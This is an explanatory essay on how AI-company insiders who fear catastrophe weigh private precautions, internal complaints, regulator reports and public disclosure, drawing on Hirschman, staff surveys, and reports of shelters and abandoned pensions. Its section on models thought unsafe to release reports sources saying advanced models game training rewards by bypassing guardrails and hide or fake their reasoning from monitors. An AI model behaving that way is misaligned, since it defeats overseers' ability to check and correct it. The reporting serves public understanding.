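# When AI Company Insiders Fear Catastrophe: Acting Privately, Raising Concerns Internally or Telling the Public

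## What choices does a worried insider have?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, resigned with a public warning about where the industry was heading. He wrote that senior people in the field tone down their language with journalists, but that he had heard "the same people express fear privately." Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* included his statement and supporting statements from two colleagues who had kept their jobs.

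The fear is that AI systems more capable than people will escape human control and kill or disempower humanity. One of the two colleagues, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Outsiders worry too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cited a 2022 survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to extinction or something about as bad. Insiders are the current and former employees, contractors and officers of the companies that build the most capable models. Deciding how to act on this fear is harder for them because they help build the systems they fear, see them before anyone else does, often own shares in the companies, and have signed agreements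 about what they may say.

### Five options

A worried insider can do five things, and four of them line up by how many people learn of the belief.

The quietest choice is private action, which means changing one's own plans without telling anyone outside one's circle why. An engineer might stop saving for retirement and move to be near her parents, with perhaps only her husband knowing the reason. Internal voice means raising the concern with managers, colleagues, the board or a company hotline. Much of this already happens. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe arguments within both companies over whether to release future models at all and whether to keep training new ones. An external report goes to a regulator, a prosecutor or a legislature, as when a safety tester tells a state official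 that the company has hidden a serious incident. Public disclosure means telling the press or the public, either under one's own name, as Hubinger did, or anonymously, as Mills's sources did.

Resigning, the fifth option, has no fixed place on this scale. An engineer who resigns and gives an unrelated reason alerts nobody to the danger. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 specifically to speak freely about the risks (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*), and he spoke to the *New York Times*.

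An insider can combine these options. Resigning without giving reasons, for example, is both exit and private action. Insiders can also speak publicly without leaving, as Hubinger did. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI, signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. They addressed it to the US government, but anyone could read it, so it counts as public disclosure rather than an external report. An insider can also take the options in sequence, starting with a manager and ending with a journalist. The reverse order is much harder, because someone who has gone to the press can no longer raise the concern privately with the board.

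### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* is the usual starting point for thinking about choices like these. Hirschman asked what people do when an organisation they belong to, or buy from, gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or they can complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them slower to leave. When leaving is easy, people tend to complain less. In one of his examples, a public school declines and the parents who care most about quality move their children to private schools, so the school loses the people who could have explained what was wrong with it. An AI company is in a similar position if its most frightened researchers resign.

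That pessimistic account doesn't always hold. In East Germany in 1989, mass emigration prompted people who wanted to stay to protest, and Hirschman later acknowledged that exit had set off voice there. The two Anthropic researchers who spoke up after a colleague's resignation seem to be a very small example of the same effect.

Hirschman had already reworked the scheme in an essay that shares the book's title, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), first printed in 1974. Several of its points fit AI companies better than shops. He argued that customers go elsewhere if a firm's food starts to taste worse, but speak up if it becomes a health hazard. Where the public interest is at stake, some people find taking part rewarding in itself rather than a burden. On that reasoning, fear of extinction should lead many employees to speak up. But Hirschman also argued that everyone benefits from a better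 public policy whether or not they fought for it, so people who care intensely may stay quiet and hope that somebody else will fight for it. Because of this, silence among an AI company's staff is weak evidence that they aren't worried.

Hirschman's other argument for voice is that people who complain explain what is wrong, which he contrasted with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Their explanations matter most when producers don't know how to supply what people want. AI alignment is an example, since Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A company in that position badly needs to know what its departing researchers think it has got wrong, but it may not even notice that they are unhappy. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who move back and forth between equally poor suppliers, so that each supplier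 gains customers as fast as it loses them. Researchers who move between OpenAI and Anthropic could replace one another in the same way.

Hirschman's scheme leaves out private action, such as that of an employee who stays, says nothing, does excellent work and rearranges her savings around the possibility that it all ends badly. Later researchers who applied the scheme to the workplace added a fourth response, neglect, which roughly means putting less effort into the job. That is closer but still doesn't describe her, because she may be working harder than ever. The scheme omits private action because in Hirschman's cases leaving gets a person away from the trouble, as when a child moves to a new school and gets better lessons. Resigning doesn't get anyone away from a global catastrophe, so an AI researcher who wants to look after herself has to do something other than leave.

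Hirschman's category of "voice" also needs to be divided, because it covers both talking to a manager and giving a newspaper interview, which are very different acts for someone who holds company secrets.

### A belief and a confidential fact

An insider can share a belief, such as "I think there is a 10% chance of extinction," or a confidential fact, such as "The unreleased model did such-and-such in testing." The phrase "speaking out" covers both, and confusing them can do harm in two ways. Staff may keep quiet about their beliefs for fear of breaking a rule that doesn't apply, or they may feel entitled to speak and reveal information they promised to keep confidential.

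In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), asking the companies to accept four principles on criticism and the reporting of risks. Saunders, a signatory who had worked at OpenAI, then distinguished three kinds of information and explained which kind each principle covers in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

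- Personal opinions, and facts already public. Staff should be able to voice these anywhere, and companies should not use contracts to stop them.
- Confidential information, which is anything nonpublic about the company, including internal discussions and safety measures that give it no commercial edge. Where this bears on a risk, it should go first through an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent expert body. A company with an open culture would let staff discuss much of it in public as well.
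- Trade secrets and other intellectual property, the knowledge of how systems work that a rival would need to copy them. Staff should keep these out of public discussion. Only if the anonymous process has failed should companies tolerate a public disclosure that touches on them, and then with as little detail as possible.

Saunders presents these principles as goals for companies and lawmakers, so an insider can't rely on them as a guide to current law. The categories are still useful because they differ in what an insider may say, should say and can achieve by speaking.

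An ordinary confidentiality agreement covers internal test results but not an opinion formed from public evidence, because such an opinion reveals no secret. Whistleblower statutes and the rules against trading on material nonpublic information (facts not yet public that a reasonable investor would consider important) also chiefly concern information rather than forecasts. Sharing an opinion also differs ethically from sharing a secret, because an employee who promised to guard the company's secrets did not promise to hide her opinion about whether humanity will survive.

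An insider's belief is easy to spread but very hard to check. Axios's editors called the September warnings "impossible to validate or appraise", though they still thought members of Congress needed to hear them. An official can verify a fact and act on it, but the same fact can expose the person who passed it on, or help a competitor or an attacker.

The line between stating a belief and disclosing confidential information is sometimes unclear. An insider who says "my estimate doubled after last month's tests" has stated a belief and let slip a fact. Claims about what colleagues think are also hard to classify. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic researcher who spoke up in September, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." That describes the inside of a company, so it might count as confidential on Saunders's broad definition, even though it reveals nothing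 about any model. Coxon, by contrast, acknowledged that he was revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Those leaders had already stated their views publicly.

Mills's sources, who were not named, went further. They told a reporter that the newest models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, which is a factual claim about unreleased products. Hubinger and Marks mainly stated beliefs, and they did so under their own names. This difference is roughly what one would expect, given the risks of each kind of disclosure.

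### What ties staff to the company

Staff learn confidential facts because AI companies train and test a model before deciding whether to sell access to it. The people who build and test a model use it well before any customer does, and some models never reach customers. Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

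These are also very large businesses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion as it prepared to list its shares that November, according to ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026).

Such companies pay their staff partly in equity, often a large part, in the form of shares or rights to shares that vest, or become the employee's own, only after a set period of work. At Anthropic the first shares vest after six months, and Coxon left after four, as he told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied the shares behind employee options and stock units by the $83 offer price and divided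 by about 5,300 employees, which gives an average of $43.9 million each. That figure is before tax and before what option-holders must pay for their shares, and people who joined early presumably hold far more than recent hires.

Some older evidence, from a milder case, suggests how that much money might affect a frightened employee. Rusbult and Lowery's *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues* used a 1979 survey of US federal employees and found that people who had invested more in their jobs tended more towards voice and loyalty and less towards exit and neglect. If the same holds at AI companies, equity would keep staff in place and arguing. It may not hold, because a civil servant's complaint doesn't change the value of her pension, whereas a researcher's public warning might change the value of her shares. Critics suspect that such warnings raise it by advertising how powerful the product is.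 Equity thus gives an insider a motive to keep quiet and, in the eyes of sceptics, a motive to exaggerate. It also doesn't tie staff to the company for ever. On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave.

Contracts also constrain insiders. Confidentiality agreements cover facts, while non-disparagement agreements forbid criticism of the company, even when it reveals no secrets. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had tied non-disparagement agreements to equity. Saunders describes the company threatening to cancel the vested shares of departing employees who would not sign. OpenAI says in Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* that it has since reversed the policy.

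The signatures on the 2024 letter suggest that such pressure strongly affected employees. Five of the thirteen signatories still worked at an AI company. The four at OpenAI signed anonymously, and the one at Google DeepMind signed openly. Two years later, researchers still working at Anthropic were putting their names to estimates of the risk of human extinction. These cases are too few, and the companies too different, to credit the change to better contracts.

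### What the choice turns on

An insider's best choice depends largely on what she knows. If her alarm comes from published research, she can offer the public a considered opinion, which her job title makes more credible. If she watched a model break out of a test, she has evidence, which is often more useful to a regulator than to the public. The law also narrows her choice, since she may breach a contract by telling a journalist what she could lawfully tell a government agency.

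It also matters whether anyone will act on what they hear. Going public is premature if a manager is listening, but another internal memo seems pointless if the board has heard the same warning many times and carried on. Speaking can also do damage by frightening people who have no way to respond, weakening a careful company to the benefit of a careless one, or spreading details that help somebody build something dangerous.

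People outside the company would also suffer in the catastrophe, and they have had no say in the risk. The insider may look after only her own family if she owes these people nothing in particular, but private action, however sensible, is not enough if she owes them a warning.

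## What do insiders know that the public does not?

An insider who says she is frightened may have seen test results that nobody outside the company has. She may have spent years watching how its leaders make decisions. Or she may have read the same published papers as everyone else and drawn a gloomier conclusion. Most insiders probably rely on some mixture of these, and the public can't tell how much each contributes if an insider says only that she is frightened.

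### What a listener could check

Unpublished test results are the easiest kind of inside information to check, at least for people with the right access. For example, the logs will usually show whether a model broke out of its test environment. An official with the power to demand those logs or an independent assessor working inside the company could settle the matter, but the public has to wait for the company to publish.

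Insiders' knowledge of how a company and its leaders behave is harder to establish. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) described his junior job at the company in 2022 and 2023. He recalled that before he joined, a co-founder privately assured him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder. Only one other person could confirm that conversation, and Vendrov was recalling it years later. He warned that the company is now full of silos and that he has very little idea what happens there overall. He also favoured emotionally intense moments, partly to stay within the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. The public can learn more from accounts like his about personal encounters than about how a company decided to train or release a model. Such accounts are more convincing when several former colleagues independently describe the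 same habit.

A judgement, such as Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%, is different again because nobody can check a probability attached to a single event in the next decade. Anyone can examine the reasoning behind it, though, and if that reasoning rests on published evidence, the insider is offering expertise that an equally expert outsider could also provide. The number can also mislead people who aren't used to it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explained that 10% can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas most people hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

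### Two and a half months of foresight

In May 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, published an attempt to measure what insiders gain from secret information. *How useful is the information you get*, written mainly by Buck Shlegeris, with Anders, compares a crystal ball showing everything Shlegeris would know *n* months from now with a job at a frontier AI company and the private information that comes with it. The post asks how large *n* would have to be for him to value the two equally, if he cared only about learning things that help AI go well.

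His median guess was 2.5 months. The company staff he asked gave a similar median, though he noted that nobody had surveyed them properly and that he wasn't very sure of the figure.

The estimate depends on which outsider is compared with insiders. Shlegeris constantly talks to company researchers and hears a good deal of gossip, so 2.5 months is what a job at a company would add for someone already very well informed. A senator knows much less, but much of what she is missing compared with Shlegeris is public, or at least circulating among researchers, and she could learn it by hiring a good adviser. Employees do not learn everything either, because companies restrict information internally. Shlegeris guessed that a technical employee closes somewhat more than half of the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher like him and the chief executive. Employees also rely on rumour for news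 of rival companies, as he does.

He thought the most valuable inside knowledge concerned safety work and corporate attitudes. Employees know far more than outsiders about how companies train models to behave well, what goes wrong and how staff fix it. For example, companies have published very little about how they do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Employees can also see how their colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned, and whether they are likely to make good decisions under pressure. Outsiders find this hard to judge, but Shlegeris pointed out that it isn't secret.

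He ranked knowledge of what the models can do second. OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months. Someone who knew about either would have had a real head start. By the spring of 2026, though, companies were usually releasing models soon after testing them. Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos a month after its staff started using it, even though it did not then plan to release the model. Insiders also get things wrong. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised the people who built it.

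He considered secrets about algorithms and model design the least important. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic did know the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide a computing budget between model size and training data, before DeepMind published them. But the best freely downloadable models were not far behind the secret ones, which suggests that the leading companies weren't hiding much. And most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on such details.

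If Shlegeris is roughly right, secret information explains little of the disagreement over catastrophic risk. Hubinger's forecast covers a decade, and seeing ten weeks further ahead should rarely turn a 1% estimate into a 30% one. Some company employees told Shlegeris that inside information had moderately changed their views on misalignment, while others said it had made little difference. He didn't say whether those whose views changed became more or less worried.

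But an insider's advantage can be much greater than the 2.5-month average. An employee might learn nothing important for two years and then watch a model sabotage its own safety test.

Shlegeris also predicted that competition would at first shrink the gap by forcing companies to release models quickly. The gap could then widen sharply if one company pulled ahead by using its AI to speed up its research. That company would be under less pressure to sell its best model, so outsiders would be judging the technology by weaker products. Outsiders might also hear less gossip, and because progress would be faster, being two months behind would mean missing more.

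For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. The most common reasons they gave were keeping an advantage over competitors and saving scarce computing power. The most common counterargument was that companies need the revenue.

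### Models that staff think unsafe to release

The Axios report of 24 November 2026 suggests that the gap had started to widen. Mills's sources said that many employees no longer believed Anthropic and OpenAI could safely release their strongest internal models. In this account, models were held back mainly because they were dangerous rather than for commercial advantage.

The sources described two technical problems. First, companies improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning these rewards by cheating, including by bypassing safety guardrails. Second, researchers had relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or produced a false version to satisfy human monitors. Several employees also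 said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

The report is good evidence that staff at both companies were seriously arguing about release. It draws on more than two dozen people, which is a lot for a story of this kind, and the companies' on-the-record replies were consistent with it. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. There is also public evidence that the unreleased models exist and are powerful, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which Mills attributed to unreleased models.

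It is much less clear how widespread the fear is. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so two dozen people would be about half a percent of its workforce even if they all worked there, and some of the sources worked at neither company. "Many employees" is presumably the sources' impression of what their colleagues think. Readers also can't tell whether the sources ran the tests themselves or heard about them from others. If they heard about them, a dozen accounts might trace back to one alarming experiment. The phrase "difficult, if not impossible" to control could also describe either a hard engineering problem or one that can't be solved. The sources themselves disagreed about this, as some thought the problem fixable and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

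These gaps are hard to fill when sources are anonymous, because the details that would help a reader judge a source, such as her team and what she saw, would also identify her. An official who could question the same people in confidence would learn far more than the newspaper's readers did.

### What staff expect from AI

Anthropic has surveyed its staff more systematically. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked employees and the American public mostly the same questions. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

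*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees, around a quarter of its workforce, from every department over four days in August 2026. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. The staff answers were unweighted, so keen or worried employees may be overrepresented. The public could answer "don't know", which the researchers excluded, whereas staff could only skip a question. None of this could plausibly explain a gap of 52 percentage points. When Morning Consult repeated the survey in September, the public figure rose to 44%.

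Staff and the public largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The researchers concluded that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theories of the labour market. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of staff.

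That explanation seems right, since people who watch each new model outdo the last one will expect the next to do the same. The Riemann proof, which came within months of the survey, also gives some support to the staff's optimism about capabilities. But a powerful AI need not be dangerous, and someone could expect Nobel-level discoveries by 2030 and no catastrophe. The survey covered what AI would be able to do, how widely people would adopt it, how independently it would work, how much time it would save and whether displaced workers would find new jobs. It did not cover extinction or loss of control.

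There seems to be no published survey of an AI company's staff on the chance of catastrophe. The closest substitute is a set of interviews by Field and colleagues, in which 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. However, the interviewers had asked them about that very subject, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. Ten were recruited through personal recommendations and the network of a training programme for AI safety researchers. Claims about how much insiders fear catastrophe therefore rest on individual statements, anonymous sources and small samples like this one.

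### Does alarm inside mean high risk outside?

Alarm among AI company staff doesn't necessarily mean they have learned of some great danger, because some people go to work at these companies because they are already alarmed. Nolan reported that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. Many belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and came to rank AI among humanity's most neglected risks. Anthropic's seven founders had left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough.

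*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) illustrates how much self-selection might matter. Before the event, held at Harvard University, the median audience member put the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment at between 40% and 60%. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Differences in wording and two years of progress in AI explain some of the gap. Even so, people who chose to attend a talk gave far higher numbers than specialists did, presumably without access to confidential company information.

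An insider who changed her mind after joining deserves more attention than one who took the job because she was already afraid. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. A safety researcher who arrived worried would be alarmed 90% of the time if the risk were high and 80% of the time if it were low, so her alarm should raise the listener's estimate only to about 11%. An engineer who joined to build billing software, with no opinion about extinction, might become alarmed 40% of the time if the risk were high and 10% of the time if it were low. Her alarm should raise the estimate to about 31%.

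Marks remarked that senior employees are more concerned, and Coxon made the same observation, as TechSpot reported. People may worry more as they learn more, but selection could also explain the pattern. Anthropic's longest-serving staff are the most likely to have come from the safety movement, so they would be more concerned even if they had learned nothing in their time there.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction. Some of the most frightened people refuse to work at these companies, and others, like Coxon, leave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Few of those researchers are likely to apply for a job there. Those who join and stay believe in the danger but find the work acceptable, so they may be more hopeful than the outsiders who know the subject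 best.

Unfamiliarity with the arguments may also explain some of the calm outside AI companies. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reported that the AI experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or being worried leads people to learn them.

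Once hired, staff influence one another. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, leads employees through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that have produced "a constellation of beliefs", according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). If many employees formed their views from the same essays, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached their views independently. Academics may also be influenced by their peers. Field and colleagues found them more sceptical than company researchers that AI could improve itself explosively, and some of that scepticism may come from other academics.

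Many people took Hubinger's warning as marketing for the share sale that followed weeks later, a reasonable suspicion that doesn't explain very much. Axios noted that influential figures had been giving similar estimates for years. One of them, Hinton, put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and no longer works for an AI company. Nolan reported that Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product to advertise. The company's share prospectus also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence either way, because companies list every danger they can think of in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits.

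AI companies have an interest in appearing safe, because frightened customers may go elsewhere and frightened legislators may restrict their products. This pushes staff towards silence, so some worried insiders probably say less than they believe.

The two financial motives favour different statements, so they don't simply cancel out. "Our technology is extraordinarily dangerous and we are the careful ones" serves both motives, so a listener should discount it heavily. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is harder to explain as salesmanship, since it makes the company look neither competent nor safe. The complaint by Mills's sources that their executives are out of touch also does nothing to raise the share price, and those who still work for the companies could lose their jobs for making it.

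Better evidence would not be hard to collect. Anthropic took four days to poll 1,334 employees about jobs and scientific discovery. An outside body could run a similar anonymous poll at every frontier company, asking staff how likely they think a catastrophe is, what they thought before they joined, and whether anything they have seen at work changed their minds.

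## Is it fair to protect oneself and say nothing?

Stories of AI leaders stocking up for disaster and AI researchers giving up on their pensions have circulated for about a decade. The documented cases are fewer and more ambiguous than these stories suggest, though readers often take the stories as proof that insiders secretly expect the worst. Several of the best-known cases involve people who have never worked for a leading AI company.

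### What people have done

The most recent story concerns Anthropic. According to Vesti.az (2026), an Azerbaijani news site summarising a *Wall Street Journal* article, people at the company in its early days seriously discussed buying land in remote parts of the United States as a refuge from an AI catastrophe, but did not complete a purchase. The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026), which also draws on the *Journal*'s reporting, says some employees are now scouting remote properties. The article describes only a search, although its headline mentions tech workers buying bunkers. These second-hand accounts are evidence of some early discussion and perhaps some recent searching, but not of a purchase.

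The early talk about land is easy to believe. When Vendrov joined in late 2022, about forty people shared the office, and he recalls someone saying at lunch that they were all there because they worried about "x-risk" (existential risk). A teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool, and there was an awkward pause. But in a company that small, a conversation about land may have involved only a handful of people, and it is poor evidence about the thousands who work there now.

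Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025) took the remark from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In Hao's telling, the bunker would protect the company's core scientists once governments began competing for the technology, so the danger Sutskever had in mind came at least partly from other people. Going inside would be optional. OpenAI does not appear to have built a bunker.

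Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, told the *New Yorker* in 2016 that he had guns, gold, potassium iodide, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and "a big patch of land in Big Sur I can fly to". Harrison Dupré treats this as preparation for an AI disaster, but Altman didn't name a cause when he listed the supplies. Potassium iodide protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine, which suggests nuclear war or a reactor accident. In the same interview, Altman mentioned an attack by AI, an engineered virus and a nuclear war over scarce resources.

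The clearest cases among company staff involve retirement savings. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese republication of a 2025 *Business Insider* article by Rob Price, describes two. Daniel Kokotajlo stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28, because he was increasingly worried that AI threatened human survival. He planned to have less money each year than the year before, and said he knew many other AI researchers doing the same. But he joined OpenAI only in 2022, so nothing he saw there can explain the decision. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, said on a podcast that he had stopped too, though his reason wasn't obviously fear. He expected AGI soon and found it hard to imagine his money sitting in an account until he was 60, when the world would be so different.

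The most detailed account of a shelter comes from outside the leading companies. "Henry", a pseudonym, worked at a small safety research lab near San Francisco and put the chance of AI threatening everyone's survival within a few years at about 50%. He wanted to be able to survive a pathogen that AI had designed or helped to design. He planned to buy a tent made for growing plants, keep the air pressure inside higher than outside, stack professional filters over the intake, and fill the tent with supplies. He expected to spend less than $10,000, including three years of food, but later turned to buying land in California for a more permanent shelter. He had also sworn off dating and was giving a third of his income to AI safety charities. He asked Price not to use his name because people look down on "preppers", especially if the disaster never arrives.

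Other stories have even less to do with company staff. Ulrik Horn, an entrepreneur in Stockholm, founded Fonix to sell ready-made shelters for $39,000 and had taken advance orders. The Korea Daily reports that foundations linked to FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder invested $500 million in Anthropic, discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there but never did. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the data company Palantir, has a New Zealand passport and a large property in the country. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company does build AI models, has a large underground space at his Hawaii estate that he calls a "little shelter". Harrison Dupré's account does not link either man's property to a belief about AI.

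Some executives also have a more ordinary reason to take precautions, which is that they face threats of violence. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Altman's house. Five days later a man slipped into Anthropic's lobby and told a guard that one of its top executives was "going to be killed", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by The Currency, an Irish business site. A remote house with good locks may be a response to such threats.

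### What a shelter reveals about its owner

Even when AI is the reason for a shelter, the purchase shows surprisingly little about how likely its owner thinks a catastrophe is. Suppose a shelter costs $10,000 and has a 10% chance of saving its owner in a catastrophe. Suppose also that she values her life at $10 million, in the sense that she would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. US agencies use somewhat higher figures when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules. If the catastrophe comes, the shelter is worth 10% of $10 million, or $1 million, to her. It therefore pays for itself once the chance of catastrophe, over the years the shelter would last, reaches

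10,000 / (0.1 × 10,000,000) = 0.01, or 1%.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the threshold a good deal.

| Shelter | Chance of catastrophe at which it pays |
|---|---|
| $10,000, as above | 1% |
| Same, but only a 1% chance of saving its owner | 10% |
| Same as the first, but it protects a family of four | 0.25% |
| Same as the first, but the owner values her life at $50 million | 0.2% |
| A $39,000 shelter that works as well as the first | 3.9% |

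Machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2022 typically put the risk at 5%. Anyone who shares that estimate, and expects much of the risk to fall within the shelter's lifetime, has reason to buy the cheap shelter. The purchase would then reveal nothing beyond what researchers have already said in a survey. It would be equally consistent with an estimate of 2% or 50%, and we know Henry's estimate is 50% only because he told a reporter.

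Wealth weakens the inference further. d'Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, put the average paper wealth of the company's employees at $59 million when its shares began trading, though it has since fallen with the share price. For someone with $59 million, spending $10,000 is like a household worth $200,000 spending about $34 on a fire extinguisher, which people do without expecting a fire.

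The 10% chance of surviving inside the shelter is the most doubtful figure. A filtered tent might work against an engineered disease, but it would presumably do very little against an AI that was far more capable than people, was trying to kill everyone and had years to look for survivors. Altman said in a 2023 interview that his own preparations wouldn't help if AGI went wrong. Owning a shelter therefore suggests that someone expects a disaster that some people would survive. Someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone has no reason to buy one, so the most frightened insiders may be among those who have prepared least.

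### What stopping a pension reveals

Giving up retirement saving looks like much stronger evidence, because it is expensive for anyone who turns out to be wrong. Suppose a 30-year-old can either spend $10,000 now or invest it until she is 65. At 4% a year above inflation, it would grow to about $39,500. If she values a dollar of spending equally at either age, she does better to spend the money now only if she thinks there is at least a 75% chance that she will never have a use for the savings, since 10,000 / 39,500 is about 25%. With a return of 2%, the money only doubles, and the threshold drops to 50%.

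Those figures are far above the 1% for the shelter, but they cover good outcomes as well as catastrophe, since savings can become useless either because their owner is dead or because AI has made everyone so rich that a pension no longer matters. A researcher who gave extinction a 15% chance and enormous abundance a 65% chance would pass the 75% mark while expecting things to turn out very well. Bricken's explanation fits abundance at least as well as catastrophe.

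The calculation also assumes that she needs the money. A young researcher with no savings would risk being poor in old age if she stopped contributing, so she should want to be even surer than 75% before she stops. Someone whose shares are already worth millions gives up almost nothing by stopping. Kokotajlo told Price that he had a lot of money, especially from equity, and people in that position can stop contributing even if they are only fairly modestly worried.

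Others respond to the same uncertainty by saving more. Huxiu quotes David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, who is sceptical of the grand predictions but has still increased his savings. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, regards the next few years as his last chance to build wealth for his children before social mobility ends. If human work loses its value, people who own assets will do better than people who don't. It would be hard to tell from an insider's pension decisions alone whether she expected to die, live in luxury or lose her job.

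### Why staying quiet can be fair

Much of this behaviour needs no defence. People can decide how to spend their own money and whom to tell, and a woman who moves closer to her parents doesn't have to explain the move publicly. Henry takes nothing from anyone by owning a tent. Buying filters and food years ahead may even help others slightly, since he won't be competing with them for supplies during a panic.

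The better argument for silence, I think most readers would agree, concerns the possibility of being wrong.

The shelter is worth buying at a 1% risk, and the insider loses only $10,000 if nothing happens. A false public alarm would do more harm, and to other people. Some informed people think the alarm would be false. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who takes cyberattacks and disinformation seriously, knows of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. An insider who puts the danger at 2% can sensibly protect her family without thinking she has anything new to tell the public.

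Besides, the public has already heard this warning. Anthropic put the possibility of existential catastrophe in its share prospectus, Hinton has been talking about it since 2023, and more than a thousand employees signed the July letter. One more engineer saying she is worried would add very little to what anyone interested can already read.

### What silence costs other people

That last argument is weaker than it looks, because a warning can be public without most people having taken it in. Someone who reads a warning in a prospectus also can't tell from it whether the engineers believe it. Fortune (2026) observed that neither Hinton's departure from Google nor Sutskever's from OpenAI in May 2024 had quite the effect of Coxon's resignation. Coxon's post drew more than 174 million views, according to The Korea Daily, although its central claim was years old. One person can account for several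 views, and many who saw the post were surely unconvinced. Still, the reaction is hard to explain if everyone already knew that the people building AI were frightened of it.

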